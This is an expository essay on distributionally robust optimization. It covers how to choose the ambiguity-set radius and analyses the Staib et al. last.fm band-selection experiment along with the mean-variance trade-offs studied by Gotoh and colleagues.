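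For classes of options that are too rich for covering numbers, Duchi and Namkoong use localised Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the options with small losses can fit random noise. In one of their regression examples, the options are Lipschitz functions (functions with bounded slope), and ρ has to grow in proportion to $n^{1/3}$. The radius ρ/n still shrinks as n grows, but more slowly than if ρ were constant.

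The explicit constants make the certificate weak in small samples. For the 161,700 sets, a 5% failure probability requires t = 16.8 and therefore ρ = 151. With a thousand listeners and play counts of up to 10,000, the correction $11M\rho/3n$ is then about 5,500 plays. For any set that averages less than that, the certificate's lower bound on the true average is negative. At ρ = 10 the theorem gives no guarantee even for a single option, because it requires ρ to be at least 22.4.

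### Setting ρ to reach a coverage target

The classical method makes the ball large enough to contain the true distribution with, say, 95% probability. If there were 100 types of listener, large-sample theory would set ρ at 62, which is half the 95% point of a chi-squared distribution with 99 degrees of freedom. The penalty on each option would then be 11.1 standard errors. That is far too much, because the ball allows for errors in the frequencies of all 100 types at once, while the designer only needs to bound an average.

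No chi-squared ball around the sample contains a continuous distribution. A ball based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution's mass must move to turn it into another, can contain one. But Liu and colleagues note that the required radius shrinks only as $n^{-1/d}$, where $n$ is the number of users and $d$ is the dimension of the data. With ten dimensions, halving the radius takes 1,024 times as many users.

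Empirical likelihood, Art Owen's statistical method, sets the size of the ball according to the quantity the designer wants to bound. For the average of one fixed option, it again gives ρ = 1.35. Duchi and Namkoong report that Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong extended this to optimisation in 2016 and showed that the optimal worst-case loss is a calibrated upper confidence bound on the lowest expected loss that any option achieves. If one option is uniquely best, the number of options does not enter the calculation, because with enough data the method almost always chooses that option or one very close to it.

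A thousand listeners and thousands of nearly tied sets are far from that limit. The bound is also on the loss of the best option, and the option the designer chose may have a higher loss. In 2016, Lam sought a stricter bound, one that holds for all decisions at once with a chosen probability. According to *From Data to Decisions*, he found that both chi-squared and relative-entropy balls give such a bound in the limit if their radii are scaled properly.

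### Setting ρ by the rate of disappointment

In *From Data to Decisions*, Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn require the probability of disappointment to fall at least as fast as $e^{-rn}$ as $n$ grows, whatever the true distribution. They look for the rule that predicts the lowest costs while meeting this requirement, and they consider every rule that depends continuously on the sample's frequencies, not only DRO rules. When there are finitely many possible outcomes, the single best rule is the worst-case expected cost over a relative-entropy ball of fixed radius $r$.

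Relative entropy is not symmetric, and their ball uses the sample as the first argument, so the adversary can put weight on outcomes that nobody in the sample had. Consider again the option that causes a loss of 100 for one user in 2,000, and a sample of 1,000 that contains no affected user. If the designer knows that a loss of 100 is possible and sets r to 0.01, the adversary can assume that up to 1% of users suffer it. The worst-case average is then about 1, above the true average of 0.05. The bound would fail only if more than 1% of users were affected, and the probability of drawing a sample of 1,000 with no affected users would then be less than $e^{-10}$.

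With d possible outcomes, their bound on the probability of disappointment at a finite n is $(n+1)^de^{-rn}$. The factor $(n+1)^d$ hardly matters as n goes to infinity, but it is enormous in small samples. For 100 types of listener (d = 100) and n = 1,000, the bound drops below 5% only when r exceeds about 0.69, which corresponds to a ρ of roughly 690.

The authors call DRO optimal because no other such rule can predict a lower cost without a worse rate of disappointment. Optimality here refers to how tight the predicted cost is. The true cost of the decision depends on the unknown distribution, so they can't minimise it directly and minimise an upper bound on it instead.

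Keeping r fixed also has a drawback as data accumulate. The table compares a ball whose radius shrinks as 10/n with one whose radius stays at 0.01. The penalties are in standard deviations of the option's value, and the failure probabilities are nominal values for a single option.

| Users | Shrinking ball: penalty | Shrinking ball: failure | Fixed ball: penalty | Fixed ball: failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
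| 100 | 0.447 | $e^{-10}$ | 0.141 | $e^{-1}$ |
| 1,000 | 0.141 | $e^{-10}$ | 0.141 | $e^{-10}$ |
| 10,000 | 0.045 | $e^{-10}$ | 0.141 | $e^{-100}$ |
| 100,000 | 0.014 | $e^{-10}$ | 0.141 | $e^{-1000}$ |

Unless the population might change, a designer who keeps the ball the same size as the sample grows to 100,000 users could be rejecting better options only to reduce an already negligible risk to $e^{-1000}$.

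### Calibration without a complexity term for the options

Liu and colleagues found a way to get a uniform guarantee without measuring the complexity of the options. In their "smoothed" ball, the adversary may first alter the sample slightly, within a tolerance ε, and then move away from the altered sample by up to r in relative entropy. An option that looks good only at the exact points observed no longer gets a good score. When they measure the alteration with a distance called Lévy–Prokhorov, the chance that the bound fails for any option is at most

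$$\left(\frac8\epsilon\right)^{C(\epsilon/2)}e^{-rn},$$

where C(ε/2) is the number of balls of radius ε/2 needed to cover the space of possible data. A radius of order 1/n is therefore enough for a fixed failure probability, as with the chi-squared ball, and the class of options can be as rich as the designer likes.

The bound now depends on the complexity of the data, which the paper describes as "no free lunch". If each user is a single number between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.1, ten balls cover the space, and a 5% guarantee needs rn, the counterpart of ρ, to be about 47. With three numbers per user, covering the space takes at least 1,000 balls, and rn has to exceed 4,000. A listener's play counts for 100 shortlisted bands are 100 numbers, which would need at least $10^{100}$ balls. For the music service, a guarantee based on counting the 161,700 sets needs a much smaller value.

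### Why a valid certificate can need too large a ρ

To choose well, a designer only needs to rank the options correctly. A certificate must hold for the value of whichever option ranks highest, which requires a larger penalty. When standard errors differ between options, the extra penalty can make the ranking worse.

Suppose two sets of bands have sample averages of 100 and 80 plays among a thousand listeners, with standard deviations of 500 and 100. Their standard errors are 15.8 and 3.2. If the errors are independent and the designer knows nothing else about the sets, the first is better with a probability of about 89%. DRO nevertheless chooses the second as soon as ρ exceeds 1.25. At ρ = 15, the value that the union bound called for, the first set would need a lead of 69 plays to win. (If the first set was the best-looking of many noisy ones, its lead is less convincing and some penalty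 is reasonable.)

The guarantees of Duchi and Namkoong point the same way. They show that the robust choice has an expected loss of at most

$$\min_\theta\left\{R(\theta)+2\sqrt{\frac{2\rho}{n}\mathrm{Var}\big(\ell(\theta,X)\big)}\right\}+\frac{C\rho}{n},$$

where R(θ) is the population loss and C depends on the problem. A larger ρ makes this bound more likely to hold but also raises it. In classical estimation problems with large samples, they find that the robust estimate has a bias of order $\sqrt{\rho/n}$, while its variance is the same as that of the best standard estimate. Increasing ρ in such problems adds bias and gains nothing in variance.

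The same distinction appears in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (Guo, 2026), which trains one model to predict the distribution and another to predict the ball's radius. Split-conformal calibration then corrects the radius by checking, on cases held back from training, how often the ball would have been large enough. In experiments on stock ordering, portfolios and shifted data, the learned and calibrated balls could be more reliable, but they did not necessarily have smaller radii or lead to better decisions.

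*Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) combines both aims in one training objective. The radius starts as an estimate of a high quantile of the forecast error, and further training adjusts it to improve the decisions. Separate terms in the objective keep the radius from growing too large or collapsing. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) keeps the older goal of containing the true distribution, with a radius that shrinks to zero as calibration data and simulated scenarios accumulate. These methods suit a designer who decides repeatedly as conditions change and can learn from past forecasts, but a music service that picks its bands once has no such forecasts.

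### Choosing ρ by cross-validation or the bootstrap

If the aim is the best held-out mean, the designer can estimate that mean for several values of ρ and choose the value with the highest estimate. In five-fold cross-validation, the service would divide its thousand listeners into five groups of 200. For each ρ, it would choose bands using four groups, evaluate them on the fifth, and repeat until each group had been the test group once. With the bootstrap, the service would instead draw a thousand listeners from the sample with replacement, choose bands for them for each ρ, and evaluate each choice on the 37% or so of listeners who weren't drawn. Repeating this many times also gives a rough idea of how much the result varies from sample to sample.

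Including ρ = 0 among the candidates makes it possible to select plain sample-average optimisation. In the portfolio problem studied by Gotoh, Kim and Lim, a designer who looked only at the estimated mean would have chosen ρ = 0 and given up a large reduction in variance. A designer who also wants low variance has to compare the mean and variance at different values of ρ, which trace out what Gotoh, Kim and Lim call a mean–variance frontier.

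Cross-validation can't settle small differences between values of ρ. Suppose two values lead to different bands, and the difference in play counts has a standard deviation of 200 across listeners. Even with all thousand listeners, the estimated average difference has a standard error of about 6 plays, so a real advantage of 3 plays would often go undetected. The winning ρ's score is also too optimistic, for the same reason that the best-looking set of bands does worse than expected.

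A designer who also needs a certificate can get one from listeners who weren't used to choose either ρ or the bands. Suppose the service makes all its choices using 800 listeners and holds out the other 200. The chosen set is fixed before it is tested on those 200, so the ordinary one-sided 95% bound applies however many sets the service searched. With a standard deviation of 500 plays, this bound is 58 plays below the 200 listeners' average. The union bound with ρ = 15 is 87 plays below the average of all 1,000, even without Bernstein's omitted term. However, the service bases its choice on 800 listeners instead of 1,000, and with only 200 test listeners, a few obsessive fans could still make the normal approximation unreliable.

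## What happened when bands were chosen for 360,000 listeners from a sample of 1,000?

Staib and colleagues report that DRO chose better bands for unseen listeners than sample-average optimisation did, and that its results varied less. In each of 64 trials, they drew 1,000 last.fm listeners at random, solved both problems for those listeners with ρ = 10, and evaluated both choices on everyone else. They did this for several values of k, the number of bands to choose.

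The design suits the question well. The training listeners are a random sample, so a change in the population can't explain any difference between the methods. The held-out listeners are nearly the whole population, so there is almost no doubt about which of the two chosen sets is better within a trial.

### Bands as facilities

The task is a version of facility location, in which a planner opens k sites and each customer uses whichever open site suits them best. Here the bands are the sites, the listeners are the customers, and play counts measure how well a band suits a listener. If $r^i_j$ is the number of times listener i has played band j, then

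$$f_i(S)=\max_{j\in S} r^i_j.$$

A listener might have played band a 40 times, band b 25 times and band c 60 times. Adding c to an empty set gives this listener 60 plays of value, but adding it to {a} gives only 20 more. Adding b to {a} gives nothing, because the listener already has a band they prefer. These diminishing returns make the function submodular.

Diminishing returns make it fairly easy to optimise the sample average. A greedy algorithm starts with no bands and repeatedly adds the one that raises the average most. Suppose its current set falls short of the best set of k bands by g. Adding all k of those bands would close the gap, and because of diminishing returns, their separate gains add up to at least g. At least one of them therefore closes g/k or more, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After k steps, the remaining gap is at most $(1-1/k)^k$ of the best value, which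 is always below 1/e, or 37%. The greedy set therefore reaches at least 63% of the best sample average, and at least 70% for k = 3.

This argument fails when an adversary chooses the weights. Suppose one listener likes only band a, another likes only band b, and the adversary may put all the weight on either of them. Each band alone then has a worst-case value of zero, so a greedy algorithm gains nothing from its first choice, even though the two bands together would please both listeners. Krause and colleagues proved in 2008 that no efficient algorithm can guarantee any positive fraction of the best value for the general problem of maximising the minimum of several submodular functions, unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe.

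Staib and colleagues avoid this obstacle by solving an easier problem, in which the designer may choose a probability distribution over sets of bands. If there is room for only one band in the two-listener example, tossing a coin between a and b gives each listener half a unit on average, so the worst case is one half instead of zero. Delage makes the more general point in *"Dice"-sion Making under Uncertainty* that a random choice in DRO might outperform every fixed one when the available choices do not form a convex set.

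However, the adversary must choose its weights before the random draw. The worst-case guarantee holds only on average over draws, but a service that features one set of bands gets the result of a single draw.

### How the solver works

The solver gives each band j a probability $x_j$ of inclusion, and these probabilities add up to k. The multilinear extension, written $F_i(x)$, is listener i's expected value when each band enters the set independently with its own probability. For facility location it has a simple form. If the solver sorts the bands from the listener's most played to their least played, then

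$$F_i(x)=\sum_j r^i_{(j)}\,x_{(j)}\prod_{l<j}\big(1-x_{(l)}\big),$$

because a band counts only when every band the listener likes more is absent. If a and b each have probability one half and c has probability zero, the listener above has an expected value of 20 + 6.25 = 26.25 plays.

The robust objective is the worst-case average of these expected values, $G(x)=\min_{p\in\mathcal P}\sum_i p_iF_i(x)$. To maximise it, Staib and colleagues use Momentum Frank–Wolfe, which Mokhtari and colleagues had developed for problems without an adversary. It starts with every probability at zero and repeats four steps for T rounds:

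1. Compute each listener's expected value, and use the exact sorting method to find the worst-case weights.
2. Draw a small batch of listeners and estimate how much a higher probability for each band would help them, counting each listener by their worst-case weight.
3. Average this estimate with those from earlier rounds. This is the momentum, and it reduces the noise that comes from using a small batch.
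4. Raise the probabilities of the k bands with the largest estimated gains by 1/T each.

After 100 rounds, a band that was among the top k in 70 of them has a probability of 0.7. The guarantee resembles the greedy one, since each small step closes about 1/T of the remaining gap. When the sample variance is high enough,

$$\mathbb E\big[G(x^{(T)})\big]\ \ge\ \Big(1-\frac1e\Big)\mathrm{OPT}-\frac{2\sqrt{kQ}}{T^{1/3}}-\frac{Lk}{T},$$

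where OPT is the best value of G, and Q and L depend on the noise in the estimates and the smoothness of the objective. To halve the larger error term, the solver needs eight times as many rounds.

The guarantee is only about 40% relative to the best distribution over sets, because in such a distribution one band's inclusion can depend on another's (for example, b is included only when a is absent), while the multilinear extension treats bands as independent.

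Smoothness matters because a minimum over many weightings can have kinks, where a tiny change in x makes the adversary switch to very different weights. Wilder's EQUATOR algorithm (2018) removes the kinks by averaging the objective over small random shifts of x. Guaranteeing an error of ε then takes a number of stochastic gradients proportional to $1/\epsilon^4$, compared with $1/\epsilon^3$ for Momentum Frank–Wolfe. Halving the guaranteed error therefore takes 16 times as many gradients with EQUATOR and eight times as many with Momentum Frank–Wolfe.

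The proof that smoothing is unnecessary requires a sample variance of at least $2\rho B^2/n$, where B is the highest possible value. At n = 1,000 and ρ = 10, the standard deviation must be at least 14% of B. The run fails this condition at the start, because every listener's expected value is zero there and so the variance is zero too.

Staib and colleagues show that the adversary always uses its whole budget if listeners have enough different values, and at ρ = 10 the number required is 21. There is then only one set of worst-case weights, so the objective has a well-defined slope. The convergence theorem requires a stronger property, a limit on how fast the slope can change, which is harder to guarantee. But the well-defined slope helps to explain why the solver worked well in practice without smoothing.

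For k = 3, Momentum Frank–Wolfe took 4.81 minutes on average. Online gradient descent, the method of Chen and colleagues (2017), took 53.23 minutes and reached a slightly lower robust objective. It is slower because it treats the problem as a repeated game, and each round adjusts the adversary's weights slightly and then solves a whole new submodular problem. Staib and colleagues bound its error by $3B\sqrt{2\rho/(nT)}$ after T rounds, so at their settings it takes about 1,800 rounds to guarantee an error below 1% of B.

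EQUATOR and a version of Frank–Wolfe without momentum both took about as long as Momentum Frank–Wolfe but found worse solutions. The version without momentum performed especially poorly with small batches. All these comparisons measure how well each algorithm maximises the robust objective on the training listeners, so they don't show whether that objective is the right one for held-out listeners.

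### The held-out results

Staib and colleagues describe the improvement in the held-out average as "clear gains, especially for small k". They also report that test performance had lower variance with DRO. In the preprint, they show the sizes of both effects only in plots.

It makes sense that DRO's advantage would be largest for small k. A few bands reach few listeners, so the sample average depends on fewer people. Suppose 5% of listeners like each candidate band, their tastes are independent, and everyone who likes a band plays it equally often. Three bands then reach 14% of listeners and twenty reach 64%. With a sample of 1,000, the standard error is about 7.8% of the average for three bands and 2.4% for twenty. At ρ = 10, the DRO penalty is 35% of the average for three bands and 11% for twenty. A single poor choice also does less harm when there are many bands, because most listeners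 will have another band they like.

Staib and colleagues plot the "mean percent improvement" but do not specify whether they calculated a percentage for each trial and averaged those, or averaged the plays first and then calculated one percentage. The order matters because averaging percentages favours the steadier method. Suppose sample-average optimisation achieves 50 plays in one trial and 150 in another, while DRO achieves 100 in both. Both methods average 100 plays, but DRO is 100% better in the first trial and 33% worse in the second, so its mean improvement is 33%.

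The distortion is much smaller in realistic cases. If DRO's results hardly vary, it is roughly the square of the sample-average results' relative standard deviation, so it would be about 1% if their standard deviation were 10% of their mean, and about 4% if it were 20%. The distortion would probably be greatest for small k, where results vary most, so it could exaggerate the pattern that Staib and colleagues found. Dividing one 64-trial average by the other would avoid the problem.

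The variance result is also ambiguous, because it could refer to variance between samples or between users. Staib and colleagues conclude from it that DRO performs "with better consistency", which suggests variance between samples, the more natural reading. But they use the same caption, "Test performance variance", on a plot for their influence-spread experiment, where the text describes variance in spread "on the test set". That could mean variation from one test case to the next, which in the last.fm experiment would be variance between users.

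If the plot shows between-user variance, the result is unsurprising, because DRO penalises that variance in the sample, and a thousand listeners usually give a fair estimate of it for the whole population. A fall in between-sample variance would be more informative, because the DRO objective has no term for it.

### How much the experiment can support

Sixty-four trials are enough to detect a large effect but not a small one. If the improvement had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across trials, its mean would have a standard error of 1.25 points, and a true gain of 1 or 2 points could easily be missed. Variances are harder to estimate, and even with normally distributed results, the standard error from 64 trials is about 18% of the variance. Both methods used the same listeners in each trial, which should make the comparison somewhat more precise.

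Staib and colleagues say they fixed a collection of candidate bands and then sampled listeners, so the 64 trials measure how the results depend on the sample of listeners, but not how they would change with other bands. They do not say how large the collection was or how they chose it.

That choice could matter a lot. The data contain just over 17 million records, each giving one listener's play count for one band, which averages about 47 bands per listener but only about 106 listeners per band. About three in four samples of 1,000 people would include no listeners of a band that size, while a band that 10% of people play would have around 100 listeners in the sample. The problem DRO has to solve is therefore very different depending on whether the candidates are famous bands or a random selection from the catalogue. The number of candidates also matters, because the optimizer's curse is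 worse with a longer list.

Both methods used approximate solvers, whose guarantees are too loose to rule out solver error as part of the difference. Such solvers usually do much better than their guarantees. But if they reached 97% of the best sample average and 99% of the best robust value, that alone could create a small gap between the methods. Staib and colleagues do not say which algorithm solved the sample-average problem, or whether they tested a single set of bands or averaged over the distribution. If they drew one set from that distribution, the draw would add variation to DRO's results.

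With 100 candidates and k = 3, there are only 161,700 possible sets, so a computer can easily find exact solutions by calculating each set's sample average and exact worst case from a thousand play counts. Rerunning the experiment this way would remove solver error and could include many values of ρ.

The last.fm experiment reports results only for ρ = 10 and ρ = 0, so testing more values would help. *Distributionally Robust Optimization is a Multi-Objective Problem* (2025) treats DRO as a trade-off between expected cost and worst-case sensitivity, which is the rate at which expected cost rises under small worst-case changes to the distribution. Changing the size of the ball, which ρ sets, gives different compromises between the two. At ρ = 10 the penalty is 4.5 standard errors, which is large for a designer who mainly wants a good average. A smaller ρ might have produced a higher held-out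 mean, or the same mean with less steadiness.

Two later papers study related problems, but neither repeats this test. *Improving minimax group fairness in sequential recommendation* (Acharya, Wardrope and colleagues, 2024) applies three kinds of DRO to improve recommendations for groups that recommender systems can serve less well than mainstream users, such as people with niche tastes. *Distributionally Robust Feature Selection* chooses a limited number of features, such as survey questions or sensors, so that models trained on them work well for several subpopulations at once. This is subset selection, as in the last.fm problem, but both papers address differences between groups rather than the error from sampling a few users out of one population.

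### What discounting obsessive listeners might contribute

Much of DRO's advantage may have come from ignoring a few extreme listeners. The experiment used raw play counts, and counts of this kind usually include a few values far above the rest. Staib and colleagues do not describe the distribution of the counts and did not test this explanation, so it is an inference.

At these settings, the variance formula holds only if no listener is more than 7.07 standard deviations above the mean, so no listener above the mean can account for more than 5% of the sample variance. This maximum share is 1/(2ρ) for any sample size. If 999 listeners average 100 plays with a standard deviation of 200, one additional listener reaches the limit at about 1,550 plays. Above that, the adversary gives that listener zero weight.

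Suppose the service must choose between a cult set and a broad set. In a sample of 1,000, a hundred listeners have played the cult set 100 times each, and one fan has played it 10,000 times. The broad set has 150 listeners with 100 plays each. The cult set averages 20 plays per sampled listener and the broad set 15, so sample-average optimisation picks the cult set, although the one fan accounts for half of that set's average. Under DRO with ρ = 10, the same fan raises the cult set's score only from 5.8 to 5.9, so DRO picks the broad set, which scores 9.9.

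Much simpler methods would make the same choice. If the service counted at most 100 plays per listener, the cult set's average would fall to 10.1 and the broad set's would stay at 15. Capped counts still have diminishing returns, so the ordinary greedy algorithm and its 63% guarantee would apply.

Shrinkage would also work. It pulls each set's average towards the typical value for all candidates, more strongly when the standard error is larger. The cult set's standard error is 10 plays and the broad set's is 1.1. If the candidate sets' true values had a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 5, shrinkage would put the cult set at 13.6 and the broad set at 14.9. Staib and colleagues didn't compare DRO with either method, so we can't tell from their experiment whether a worst-case objective adds anything to a cap on play counts.

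Obsessive fans may be genuine listeners whose plays count towards the population average, so whether ignoring them gives a better result depends on how common they are. In the table, 10% of the population play the cult set 100 times, a small additional share play it 10,000 times, and the broad set averages 15 plays per listener. Sample-average optimisation picks the cult set whenever the sample includes at least one obsessive fan, while DRO almost always picks the broad set.

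| Obsessive fans in the population | True value of the cult set | Held-out mean, sample average | Held-out mean, DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 12 | 14.5 | 15 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 18.2 | 15 |

When the fans are rare, 18% of samples include one, which leads the sample-average designer to a worse choice, so DRO's held-out mean is about 4% higher than the sample-average designer's. When fans are five times as common, the cult set is better, and DRO's mean is 17% lower. DRO is steadier in both cases because it makes nearly the same choice whichever thousand listeners the service draws.

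## Why is a steadier result easier to obtain than a better average?

A small change from the option with the best average barely lowers the average, because an average is flat at its peak. The variance across users usually isn't at its lowest there, so the same change can lower it noticeably. Gotoh and colleagues formalised this by proving that, for small amounts of robustness, the variance of the held-out reward falls in proportion to the amount of robustness, while the bias that robustness adds lowers the mean only in proportion to the square of that amount.

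Suppose a service can turn a dial x that mixes widely liked music into a playlist of one divisive genre. Half the listeners love the genre ($\epsilon_i=1$), half dislike it ($\epsilon_i=-1$), and listener i gets a value of

$$f_i(x)=1-\frac{x^2}{2}+(1-x)\,\epsilon_i.$$

The population mean is then $1-x^2/2$ and the variance is $(1-x)^2$. The mean is highest at x = 0, where its slope is zero but the variance is falling steeply. Raising x from 0 to 0.1 lowers the mean by 0.5% and the variance by 19%.

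### Their parameter δ and the ball size ρ

Gotoh and colleagues do not confine the adversary to a ball. Their adversary may choose any weights but pays a price for unequal ones. With the chi-squared distance, one of several they allow, the designer solves

$$\max_x\ \min_{p}\ \left\{\sum_i p_if_i(x)+\frac1\delta\cdot\frac1n\sum_i\tfrac12(np_i-1)^2\right\}.$$

A larger δ makes unequal weights cheaper and the objective more pessimistic, and as δ approaches zero the problem becomes sample-average optimisation. As long as no weight would go negative, the inner minimum is $\bar z-\frac{\delta}{2}s^2$. This version therefore subtracts a multiple of the variance, whereas the ball subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation. The two give the same worst-case weights when

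$$\delta=\frac1s\sqrt{\frac{2\rho}{n}},$$

where s is the standard deviation of the chosen option. For a thousand listeners, ρ = 10 and a standard deviation of 500 plays, δ is about 0.00028.

The value of δ depends on the units of the reward. If the service counted plays in hundreds, the same choice would need a δ a hundred times larger, so values of δ from different problems can't be compared. Keeping δ fixed as the sample grows also makes ρ grow in proportion to n.

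In the dial example, if the sample has equal numbers of both kinds of listener, the robust choice is x = δ/(1+δ). The table gives the corresponding ρ for a thousand listeners.

| x | δ | ρ | Mean lost | Variance removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.005% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 5 | 0.5% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 45 | 4.5% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 125 | 12.5% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 405 | 40.5% | 99% |

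Raising x from 0.01 to 0.1 removes about ten times as much variance but lowers the mean by a hundred times as much. As x increases, each further reduction in variance of the same size lowers the mean by more. Raising x from 0.5 to 0.9 removes another 24% of the original variance and another 28% of the original mean.

### The terms of the expansion

Write $\hat x_\delta$ for the choice made from a random sample and Y for a new user. Leaving out smaller terms, the result for the chi-squared distance is

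$$\mathbb E[f(\hat x_\delta,Y)]\approx\mathbb E[f(\hat x_0,Y)]-\frac a2\,\delta^2+\frac{J}{2n}\,\delta,$$

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(\hat x_\delta,Y)]\approx\mathrm{Var}[f(\hat x_0,Y)]-2a\,\delta+\frac{K}{2n}\,\delta.$$

(Gotoh and colleagues write ρ for the constant J, but here ρ already means the size of the ball.)

The terms with a come from the bias, the deliberate move away from the option with the best average. When the choice is a single number, a is the squared slope of the variance at the best option, divided by four times the curvature of the mean. Robustness is therefore more effective when the variance is steep and less effective when the mean has a sharp peak. In the dial example, a = 1. If the variance is flat at the best option, a is zero and a little robustness gains nothing from the bias.

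Because the same a appears in both lines, the bias worsens the mean by about δ/4 units for each unit of variance it removes. This ratio approaches zero as δ does.

The terms with J and K come from sampling error. A designer who maximises the sample average doesn't land exactly on the peak, and a miss in either direction loses value because the mean curves downwards away from it. This is Jensen's inequality again. In the dial example, the average loss with n listeners is 1/(2n), or 0.0005 for a thousand. Robustness can make this loss smaller or larger, because it changes how widely the choices scatter and how sharply the mean curves where they land.

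In the dial example, robustness makes the loss smaller. The robust choice is approximately $(\delta-\bar\epsilon)/(1+\delta)$, where $\bar\epsilon$ is the sample average of the $\epsilon_i$, so a larger δ makes the choice react less to an unrepresentative sample. At δ = 0.11 and n = 1,000, this recovers about 0.0001 of the 0.005 lost to the bias. In other problems, robustness makes the choice more sensitive to the sample, and J is negative. The next section examines whether a positive J can raise the mean overall.

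The theorem assumes a smooth, strictly concave reward. Gotoh and colleagues state that it applies only to small δ, but in their experiments too much robustness brought increasing harm and diminishing benefits.

### Choosing δ from the mean–variance frontier

The mean–variance frontier plots the held-out mean and variance for each value of δ. Near δ = 0, increasing δ reduces the variance with hardly any change in the mean, but at larger values the mean falls faster. To a first approximation, removing the last unit of variance lowers the mean by δ/2 units, so a designer who picks δ is choosing how much of the mean to give up for that last unit.

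The designer can't compute the true frontier without knowing the population, so Gotoh and colleagues estimate it with the bootstrap. They find the robust choice for each resample and each δ, then calculate its mean and variance on the original sample, which stands in for the population. Over many resamples, the estimated mean at each δ is the average of the means, and the estimated variance is the average of the variances plus the variance of the means. They checked the method on a simulated stock-ordering problem with known demand, where the shape of the estimated frontier came closer to the true one as the sample grew from 10 to 30 to 50.

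In Gotoh and colleagues' portfolio problem, the 50 observations were monthly returns on ten industry portfolios from April 1968 to June 1972. The investor had an exponential utility function with a risk-aversion parameter of 1. At δ = 3, the bootstrap estimate of the variance of utility fell by 42%, while expected utility fell by 0.07%. Beyond δ = 5, the reductions in variance became smaller and the loss of expected utility grew, so they considered a value between 2 and 5 reasonable.

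The 0.07% loss of utility is larger than it sounds. With this utility function, and returns written as decimals, it is equivalent to losing about 0.07 percentage points of return each month, or 0.8 points a year. For small returns, setting δ = 3 has about the same effect as raising the investor's risk aversion from 1 to 4. An investor whose risk aversion really is 1 has already accounted for ordinary risk and would need another reason to want the extra caution.

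Setting δ by the usual confidence levels produced far more cautious portfolios. Relative-entropy balls meant to contain the true distribution with 90%, 95% and 99% probability corresponded to δ = 55, 58 and 63. Gotoh and colleagues tested the portfolios on three later 50-month periods, and those built with these balls had low variance but considerably lower expected utility. More robustness reduced both the mean and the variance in all three periods.

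In a second data set, on the diagnosis of breast cancer, robustness again changed the estimated variance far more than the estimated mean. With a little robustness (δ = 0.2), the expected log-likelihood, a measure of how well the model predicts, was 1.1% better than without robustness, and its variance was 33% lower. At δ = 0.4 the gain in the mean had disappeared, but the variance was almost 40% lower.

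### Which variance falls?

The variance in the expansion is the sum of the between-user and between-sample variances:

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(\hat x,Y)]=\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{Var}(f(\hat x,Y)\mid\hat x)\big]}_{\text{between users}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb E[f(\hat x,Y)\mid\hat x]\big)}_{\text{between samples}}.$$

The between-user part is usually much larger. If play counts have a standard deviation of 500 across listeners, and the held-out average has a standard deviation of 10 across reruns, the two variances are 250,000 and 100. The between-sample part is about 0.04% of the total, so doubling or removing it would barely change the total. A designer who uses the bootstrap can easily report the two parts separately, because the procedure calculates both before adding them.

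In the dial example, DRO lowers the between-user variance but raises the between-sample variance. A small error in x hardly changes the population mean at its peak, but DRO moves the choice onto a slope, where the same error changes the mean more. With a thousand listeners and a ball of size ρ = 10, the robust choice is about $0.141-\bar\epsilon$, compared with $-\bar\epsilon$ for sample-average optimisation. The average between-user variance falls from 1.00 to 0.74, but the standard deviation of the held-out mean across samples rises from 0.0007 to 0.0045. Both standard deviations are small next to a mean of about 1, but DRO is clearly less consistent across samples.

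Lam (2021) proved in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization* that this happens generally in smooth problems with large samples. If λ is the amount of robustness, the population loss of the robust choice contains a bias term of order λ² and a term of order λ/√n that averages zero but varies from sample to sample. When ρ is fixed, λ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so both terms stay the same size relative to the loss that sampling error already causes, however many users the designer observes. The expansion of Gotoh and colleagues contains the same between-sample effect, but there it is of order δ²/n and so falls among the smaller terms.

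When the choice is between whole sets of bands, DRO can raise or lower the between-sample variance. Suppose one set has a standard deviation of 600 plays across listeners and another has 700, their true means are 60 plays apart, and their sampling errors are independent and roughly normal. The table compares sample-average optimisation with DRO at ρ = 10 for a thousand listeners, using the variance formula and treating the standard deviations as known. The better set has a mean of 160 plays in each case.

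| | Steadier set is better: sample average | Steadier set is better: DRO | Noisier set is better: sample average | Noisier set is better: DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples that lead to the worse set | 2.0% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Held-out mean | 158.8 | 159.7 | 158.8 | 156.5 |
| Between-user variance | 362,600 | 360,700 | 487,400 | 482,500 |
| Between-sample variance | 70 | 20 | 70 | 196 |

If the steadier set is better, DRO cuts the between-sample variance by about 70% but the between-user variance by only 0.5%. If the noisier set is better, DRO picks the worse set more often and nearly triples the between-sample variance, although the between-user variance still falls slightly.

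### Why sets of bands do not fit the smooth argument

A designer can adjust a dial slightly but has to choose one set of bands or another, so a small value of ρ can't reduce the variance a little for a negligible loss in the mean. In the earlier example, the two sets averaged 100 and 80 plays, with standard deviations of 500 and 100, and DRO switched from the first to the second when ρ passed 1.25. The switch lowered the sample mean by 20% and the sample variance by 96%, while smaller values of ρ changed neither.

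At the switch, the loss in the sample average equals $\sqrt{2\rho/n}$ times the fall in the standard deviation, which here is 0.05 × 400 = 20 plays. This loss is proportional to the steadiness gained, whereas near a flat peak it would be smaller. A long list of candidates can also make it smaller, because if many sets have nearly the best average, some of them are probably steadier than the best one, and switching to one of those lowers the average only slightly. Whether such sets exist depends on the catalogue, and the theorem doesn't guarantee them.

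Over many random samples, the probability of choosing each set changes gradually with ρ, but the expected mean need not follow the square rule. In the table above, a small penalty changes how often a sample leads to the worse set, and the mean rises or falls roughly in proportion to the penalty, depending on which set is really better.

Staib and colleagues assign each band a probability, which makes the choice continuous but doesn't produce a smooth peak. A listener's expected value is linear in each band's probability, so some fixed set of bands always achieves the best sample average. That set is at a corner of the space of probabilities, and the average usually falls at a steady rate as soon as the designer moves away from it.

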